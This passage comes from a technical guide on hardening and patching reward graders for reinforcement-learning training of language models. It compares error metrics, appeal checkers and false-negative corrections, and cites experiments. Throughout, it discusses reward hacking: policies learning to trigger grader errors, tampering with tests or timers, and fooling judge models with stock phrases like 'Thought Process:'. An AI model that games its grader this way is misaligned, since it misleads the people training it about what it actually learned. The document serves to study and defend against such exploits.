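Stored rollouts contain only the kinds of solution that the policy has already found. Regrading them won't reveal whether a patch rejects a more advanced method that the policy would have discovered 500 steps later. Solutions from other models and fresh attempts made after the patch can help. In the hardening trials, one grader accepted nearly all of Gemini's honest programs but only about a fifth of Opus's.

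Regrading also can't detect every change to the environment. If the patch removes a tool or blocks a website, a stored solution may still pass even though the policy could no longer produce it. Only new rollouts in the patched environment would reveal this. Load can also change the result, since a new test that takes eight seconds on an idle machine could exceed a ten-second limit when thousands of graders run at once.

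The independent judge can also make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly calls 5 percent of incorrect rollouts correct and makes no other errors. Correcting for this would lower the estimate in the worked example from 180 regressions to about 158. This error matters more when regressions are rare. If the patch had caused none, the judge would still report about five in a sample of 100, which would suggest 30 regressions overall.

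A systematic mistake by the judge is more dangerous. If the judge also accepts the exploit as correct, rejecting it will look like a regression, and the engineer may relax the patch and let the exploit back in. People should check some of the judge's decisions, especially when one type of output accounts for many of the apparent regressions.

The judge also needs a clear definition of "correct". Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed the solution, although it was better for the customer than the expected one. Without a rule on whether such loopholes are allowed, two careful judges could disagree about whether that rejection was a mistake.

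### Monitoring after release

The comparison gives the engineer a prediction to check once training resumes. In the worked example, the average reward should fall from 0.60 to about 0.54 on similar problems. Roughly 0.042 of that drop comes from blocked exploits and 0.018 from regressions. A drop of that size is therefore no evidence of a new fault, but a fall to 0.45 would suggest that the live grader is behaving differently or that the stored rollouts did not represent the policy's current work.

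The prediction holds only while the mixture of problems stays the same. Reflection AI changed its task mixture five times during the Beam run, and such a change can move the average reward even if grading doesn't change. Tracking a fixed set of problems separately helps.

On that set, engineers can count the problems whose rollouts all receive 0. They need to do this before the training software discards groups with equal rewards, which removes those problems from the record. A problem that used to produce successes and now produces none is worth checking, but its earlier successes may all have come from the exploit. The judged sample from before release can help show whether the grader is rejecting correct work or only blocking the exploit.

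Counting rejections by reason helps because the policy can adapt to some rules more easily than others. If answers the grader can't read increase when the patch goes live and then decline, the policy may just be learning the required format. If timeouts increase and stay high, the new limit may be too strict for certain problems. Reward can recover even when the patch has done damage, so engineers also have to read some of the outputs.

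Long rollouts can also be graded incorrectly while the grader is being changed. In about one of every five steps of the Beam run, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. If an engineer changes the instruction and the grader together, some rollouts that began under the old instruction will finish after the new grader is in place. They could fail for not meeting a requirement that their instructions didn't include. Recording the instruction and grader version with each rollout lets engineers score these rollouts with the old grader or leave them out.

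For a while after the release, engineers can also run the old grader on new rollouts without using its verdicts as rewards. Each disagreement is another possible regression to judge, and some involve styles that the policy had not yet discovered when the stored set was collected. Running both graders takes more compute, and it can't reveal correct work that both reject, so someone also has to review a sample of the rejections on which they agree.

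## Weighing a rejected correct answer against an accepted exploit

Comparing two versions of a grader shows an engineer roughly how many exploits a patch blocks and how much correct work it rejects. To decide whether to keep the patch, the engineer also needs to know how harmful each kind of error is. Researchers disagree about whether to judge a grader by its precision, by Youden's J, or by whether the policy can learn to trigger its errors.

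Suppose a patch to the grader cuts the false-positive rate from 10 to 1 percent and raises the false-negative rate from 5 to 15 percent. Youden's J, which is one minus the sum of the two rates, barely changes, moving from 0.85 to 0.84. Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, rises from 51 to 90 percent if the policy solves 10 percent of problems, but only from 99 to 99.9 percent if it solves 90 percent.

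### The case for precision

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, recommended raising a grader's precision even if it then rejects more correct outputs. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and set the reward to the share of tests passed. In two runs, instead of running the unit tests, they had a language model predict whether each one would pass. They scored every trained policy with the real tests on 90 other problems.

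The policy passed 49 percent of these tests before training. Its pass rate peaked at 90 percent when the real tests supplied the reward, 87 percent with a 30-billion-parameter grader, and only 70 percent with a 4-billion-parameter grader. Both graders accepted more than 90 percent of correct code. The smaller one accepted slightly more, but its precision was about 15 points lower.

Plesner and colleagues explained the difference with two premises. The first is that a policy learns to repeat wrong solutions that the grader accepts. The second is that when the grader rejects a correct solution, the policy looks for another, and most programming problems have many. If both premises hold, false positives do more harm than false negatives, which only cause extra exploration.

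The second premise fails when the grader rejects every correct solution the policy can find. The experiment is also weak evidence for the first premise, because each grader had only one training run and judged a different policy's outputs. In the example above, the old grader's precision was 51 percent with a weak policy and 99 percent with a strong one, although its error rates were the same. The smaller grader's low precision could therefore partly result from poor training rather than cause it.

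Plesner and colleagues also trained the policy with 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates. But they applied each error to a whole group of rollouts, setting every reward to 0 for a false negative or 1 for a false positive. Because the rewards were then equal, the policy learned nothing from that group, and the experiment could not show which error does more harm. In a revised version of the paper, they say that their data can't establish a general preference for precision.

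### What a tolerance of 15 percent means

The same paper has stronger evidence about random errors that affect both directions equally. In the main experiment, Plesner and colleagues swapped passes and failures in all the test results for a randomly chosen share of groups. They trained Qwen3-8B four times at each of the rates below and compared its scores late in training with those from error-free grading.

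| Share of groups inverted | J | Change in score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.7 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

Plesner and colleagues conclude that training tolerates error rates of up to 15 percent. On graduate-level science questions, even a 30 percent rate made no visible difference, although that result comes from far fewer runs.

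The harm from the patched grader's 15 percent false-negative rate depends on how the errors are distributed. Inverting every result in a group reverses that group's update. If this happens to 15 percent of groups, the other 85 percent outweigh them, and the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 70 percent of its size. Errors in individual rollouts distort the comparisons within a group, and they did more damage. Inverting all the test results of 10 percent of rollouts lowered Qwen's best score from 90.1 to 86.4 percent, and inverting 10 percent of individual test results lowered it to 85.4 percent.

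Plesner and colleagues also sampled new errors each time a problem came up. A patched grader rejects the same solution every time, so its errors can't average out over repeated attempts. The researchers leave such fixed errors to future work.

### The case for Youden's J

Rad and colleagues argue for maximising J. If errors are random, J determines the average difference in reward that the policy learns from, so the policy should learn faster from the grader with the higher J.

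The patch in the example lowers J by only 0.01, because J weights the false positive and false negative rates equally, and the patch cuts the first by nine percentage points and raises the second by ten. An engineer who followed J strictly would reject the patch, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of the two rates.

Even with random errors, J alone doesn't determine the size of the update in GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Applying that formula to the example gives a different answer for hard and easy problems:

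| True pass rate | Gap in advantages, old grader | Gap in advantages, patched grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.19 | 2.88 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 90% | 2.49 | 1.98 |

The patch strengthens the learning signal by 31 percent on the hard problem and weakens it by 20 percent on the easy one. If errors are random, an engineer who wants the policy to improve on hard problems therefore has a reason to accept the patch that J doesn't capture. (These figures assume large groups.)

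The formula can also be wrong about a particular model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicted only slower learning.

### Errors that the policy can learn

Egashira et al. and Gupta and Joshi reject the assumption that a grader's error rates stay fixed. Because a policy learns to trigger some errors and avoid others, the rates measured when the grader is patched may poorly predict those a few hundred steps later. On this view, an engineer should first ask what triggers an error and whether the policy can reproduce it.

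An experiment by Egashira and colleagues separates this claim from the case for J. One grader accepted wrong sums within a set distance of the right one, on either side. A second grader accepted errors on only one side, which halved the range. It accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, so its J was higher, but training with it produced a worse policy. A plausible reason is that it systematically rewarded overestimates or underestimates.

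One proposed way to predict how harmful an exploit will be is to measure the *conditional advantage* of its trigger, which is the average advantage a faultless grader would give to outputs containing it. It is positive if those outputs are correct more often than others in their groups. In runs with different three-token phrases as triggers, rewarding a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, because the policy learned a habit associated with wrong answers. Rewarding a common phrase with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

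An engineer can use stored rollouts to estimate how often an exploit appears and how often the outputs containing it are otherwise correct. This requires independent judgments of correctness, and the prediction has only been tested on short phrases in arithmetic problems.

If the 10 percent false-positive rate in the example comes from an exploit that the policy can repeat, a policy trained under the old grader may learn to use it in every output that would otherwise fail. That would raise the false-positive rate to 100 percent and lower J to −0.05. If the correct outputs that the patched grader rejects share a format the policy can avoid, that grader's false-negative rate falls back to 5 percent and its J rises to 0.94. The patched grader would then be far better, although the two looked equally good before the policy adapted.

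The verdict can reverse if the lost ten points are one whole solution method. Suppose this method is the only one that works on about a tenth of the problems. The patched grader then rejects everything on those problems except the occasional false positive:

| Situation | J, old grader | J, patched grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rates on the day of the patch | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Policy learns the exploit, or learns to avoid the rejected format | −0.05 | 0.94 |
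| Problems that need the rejected method | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| All other problems, if the policy doesn't learn the exploit | 0.85 | 0.94 |

If the stricter grader rejects correct solutions to problems that teach a skill the rest of the dataset doesn't, losing those problems may do more harm than a few random false positives. But the old grader keeps them useful only as long as the policy doesn't learn the exploit. Once it does, it can use the exploit on those problems too. The case for keeping the old grader is therefore strongest when its false positives are scattered mistakes that the policy can't reproduce.

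If other methods also work, the policy can switch to one of them, and rejecting a correct answer may do little harm at first. The harm may grow later if the rejected method is the one that extends to harder problems.

A practical drawback of looking at the structure of errors is that it gives no single number to maximise. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. Engineers often can't tell in advance whether a policy will find an exploit. This is easier to judge for a patch made during training, because the policy has usually already used the exploit several times. If an attacker model found the exploit instead, the policy may never reach it.

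Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of an error decides whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and that the error rate decides how bad the outcome is within each case. They list the choice between precision and J as unresolved. As a counterexample to putting precision first, they cite a checker with a precision of 25 to 39 percent. It improved training when researchers used its verdicts to weight votes between answers, but did harm when they used them to discard answers.

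As a working rule, the engineer should keep the patch in the example if the policy has already learned the exploit and the rejections of correct work are avoidable or scattered. If the patch rejects all correct solutions that use a particular method or solve a particular group of problems, the engineer should repair it before training continues.

### Why attack success is not a false-positive rate

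The false-positive rate in the formula for J is the share of the policy's own incorrect outputs that the grader accepts. Published attack success rates from hardening trials measure how often another model succeeds when told to cheat, so they should not be used in its place.

To convert an attack success rate into a false-positive rate, an engineer would need to know how often the policy tries the same attacks. Suppose hardening lowers attack success from 70 to 12 percent. If the policy attempts such an attack in 1 percent of its incorrect outputs and succeeds as often as the attacker, the exploit adds 0.7 points to the false-positive rate before hardening and 0.12 afterwards. If it attempts one in 90 percent of them, the exploit adds 63 points before and about 11 afterwards. The same drop in attack success could therefore hardly change J or raise it by more than 0.5.

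A policy in training can perfect an attack that rarely worked at first, so the attack success rate isn't an upper limit on the false-positive rate either. Attack rates help show whether a model can carry out an exploit. To measure the false-positive rate, someone has to check a sample of the policy's own outputs.

### Avoiding the choice

An engineer can often keep most of a patch's protection without accepting all of its false negatives, most directly by narrowing the rule. If the engineer finds the part of the rule that rejects correct work and recovers eight of the ten lost points without reopening the exploit, J in the example rises from 0.84 to 0.92. This takes time, because someone has to understand both the exploit and the rejected solutions. A narrower rule may also block only one version of an attack.

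Isolating the grader makes many rules unnecessary. If the policy cannot reach the tests, the timer or the stored answers, the grader doesn't have to inspect submissions for signs of tampering. In the hardening trials, moving the grader to a separate container stopped many attacks without lowering the legitimate solve rate. Gupta and Joshi cite another project that hardened graders for agents and cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with task success unchanged. Isolation requires engineering work on each environment, and some correct solutions may break if they depend on files that the container doesn't receive. It also can't stop a policy from writing code that merely fits weak tests.

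When the grader can't determine whether a rollout is honest, the engineer can leave it out of the update instead of giving it a reward of 0. Suppose a group of eight has four correct rollouts, and the grader flags one of them as suspicious. Scoring that rollout 0 gives it an advantage of −0.77, as in the earlier example of a wrong rejection. If the engineer leaves it out, it has no effect on the update, and the advantages computed from the other seven are +1.15 for the three accepted rollouts and −0.87 for the four incorrect ones.

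Withholding suspicious rollouts from training wastes the computation spent on them and removes the penalty for cheating. Ordinary failures still receive a negative advantage, so on a problem that the policy usually fails, training makes honest failures less likely but does not do the same for suspicious outputs. The policy could therefore become more likely to use the exploit, even though the exploit is never rewarded. If the withheld rollouts include every correct solution to a problem, the policy also learns nothing from that problem.

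The benefit of leaving out responses that hit the length limit can depend on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi report that it helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

Retiring the task makes sense when the instruction is ambiguous, or when the only available graders either accept the exploit or reject most correct work. It removes both errors, and losing a few tasks out of thousands has almost no effect on training. But tasks that are hard to grade often have something in common, such as an unusual answer format or several valid designs. Removing all of them narrows the training set, and the policy's average reward will not reflect what it has stopped learning. An engineer can set such tasks aside and return them once a better grader exists.

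### Sending rejections to a second checker

Engineers can also keep the strict grader and send its rejections to a second checker, as both Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues' checker, TinyV, added 6 percent to the time per training step, while Huang and colleagues' hybrid checker lengthened training by 25.7 percent.

Suppose the second checker accepts 80 percent of the correct outputs that the patched grader rejects and 2 percent of the incorrect ones. The false-negative rate falls from 15 to 3 percent, the false-positive rate rises from 1 to about 3 percent, and J rises to 0.94.

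This appeal route can also make the exploit work again. In the example, the patch blocks an exploit that appears in 9 percent of incorrect outputs. If the second checker accepts all the outputs that use the exploit, the false-positive rate rises to about 12 percent and J falls back to 0.85, where it was before the patch. The policy can then learn to repeat the exploit.

Language models used as judges are often easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6 percent. When researchers trained a policy against such a judge, 94 percent of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Another group fine-tuned its judges on phrases known to fool them, which prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. But a new search found other phrases that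 fooled the improved judges 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

Before adding an appeal route, an engineer should test the second checker on the exploits that the patch blocked. The engineer could also bar appeals of the new rule's rejections, but the route would then recover none of the correct work that the rule rejects.

### Estimating and correcting the false-negative rate

Cai and colleagues instead use appeals to estimate how often the grader rejects correct work, then change how much each verdict counts in the update.

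At each training step, Cai and colleagues send TinyV a random sample of the rollouts that a rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 6 of the 60 rejections it examines. This suggests that about 60 of the 600 rejected rollouts are correct. If all 400 accepted rollouts are also correct, the estimated false-negative rate is 60 / (60 + 400), or 13 percent. An estimate from such a small sample is unreliable, so they average it over recent steps.

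Their *forward correction* then replaces the usual advantages with fixed weights. With an estimated false-negative rate of ρ⁻, the weights are:

- for an accepted rollout, ρ⁻
- for a rejected rollout, ρ⁻ − 1

For the patched grader in the earlier example, the weights are +0.15 for an accepted output and −0.85 for a rejected one. The grader accepts a correct output 85 percent of the time, so the average weight of a correct output is 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0. The average weight of an incorrect output is 0.01 × 0.15 − 0.99 × 0.85 = −0.84, which is −J. On average, the update does not reinforce correct outputs directly, but it makes incorrect ones less likely, so correct ones become more likely. The update has the same direction as it would under faultless grading.

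The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, but Cai and colleagues' *backward correction*, which rescales the reward, needs both error rates and amplifies random variation when J is small. They also tested both corrections with inaccurate estimates of these rates. When the true false-negative rate was 20 percent, the forward correction worked about equally well for assumed rates between 10 and 30 percent, while the backward correction got worse when the rates were overestimated.

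In the experiment with format-dependent errors mentioned earlier, the grader accepted 20 percent of incorrect answers, and it rejected 5 percent of correct answers in some formats and 45 percent in others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 percent on six mathematics tests before training. It fell to 17.6 percent after training without a correction, although J was positive for every format, and reached 31.9 percent with the forward correction. (The earlier figures of 20.4 and 31.2 are those in Gupta and Joshi's survey.)

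The gains were much smaller with a real rule-based checker. The table gives average scores on the same six tests.

| Policy | Before training | Rules alone | Language-model judge alone | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
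| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals without the correction did worse than rules alone for three of the four policies, although a second checker helped in experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. Appeals may have done worse here because the second checker accepted wrong answers. Llama scored lower after training with the judge alone than it did before training, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

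The correction is least suited to the errors that make a grader patch dangerous. If the patch rejects one solution method every time, each correct output that uses the method receives −0.85. The average of zero holds only across all correct outputs, so training still pushes the policy away from that method. In the format experiment, the grader still accepted more than half of the correct answers in the worst formats. If the grader rejects every rollout on a problem, they all receive the same weight, so the weights don't distinguish correct rollouts from incorrect ones.

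An open exploit causes the opposite problem. An exploit that always passes receives +0.15, while correct outputs average zero, so the correction reinforces cheating. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the method against an exploit that the policy can learn. They also cite an experiment in which the forward correction failed on training data containing wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when researchers supplied the true error rates.

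The estimated false-negative rate is too high if the second checker accepts exploits, because they count as wrongly rejected correct answers. It is too low if the rule-based checker accepts exploits, because they add to the number of supposedly correct outputs.

Even without the correction, sampling rejections this way is an easy way to check a patch. If the second checker overturns many more rejections after the patch goes live, an engineer can read those outputs to see whether they are correct answers or versions of the exploit that the second checker wrongly accepts.
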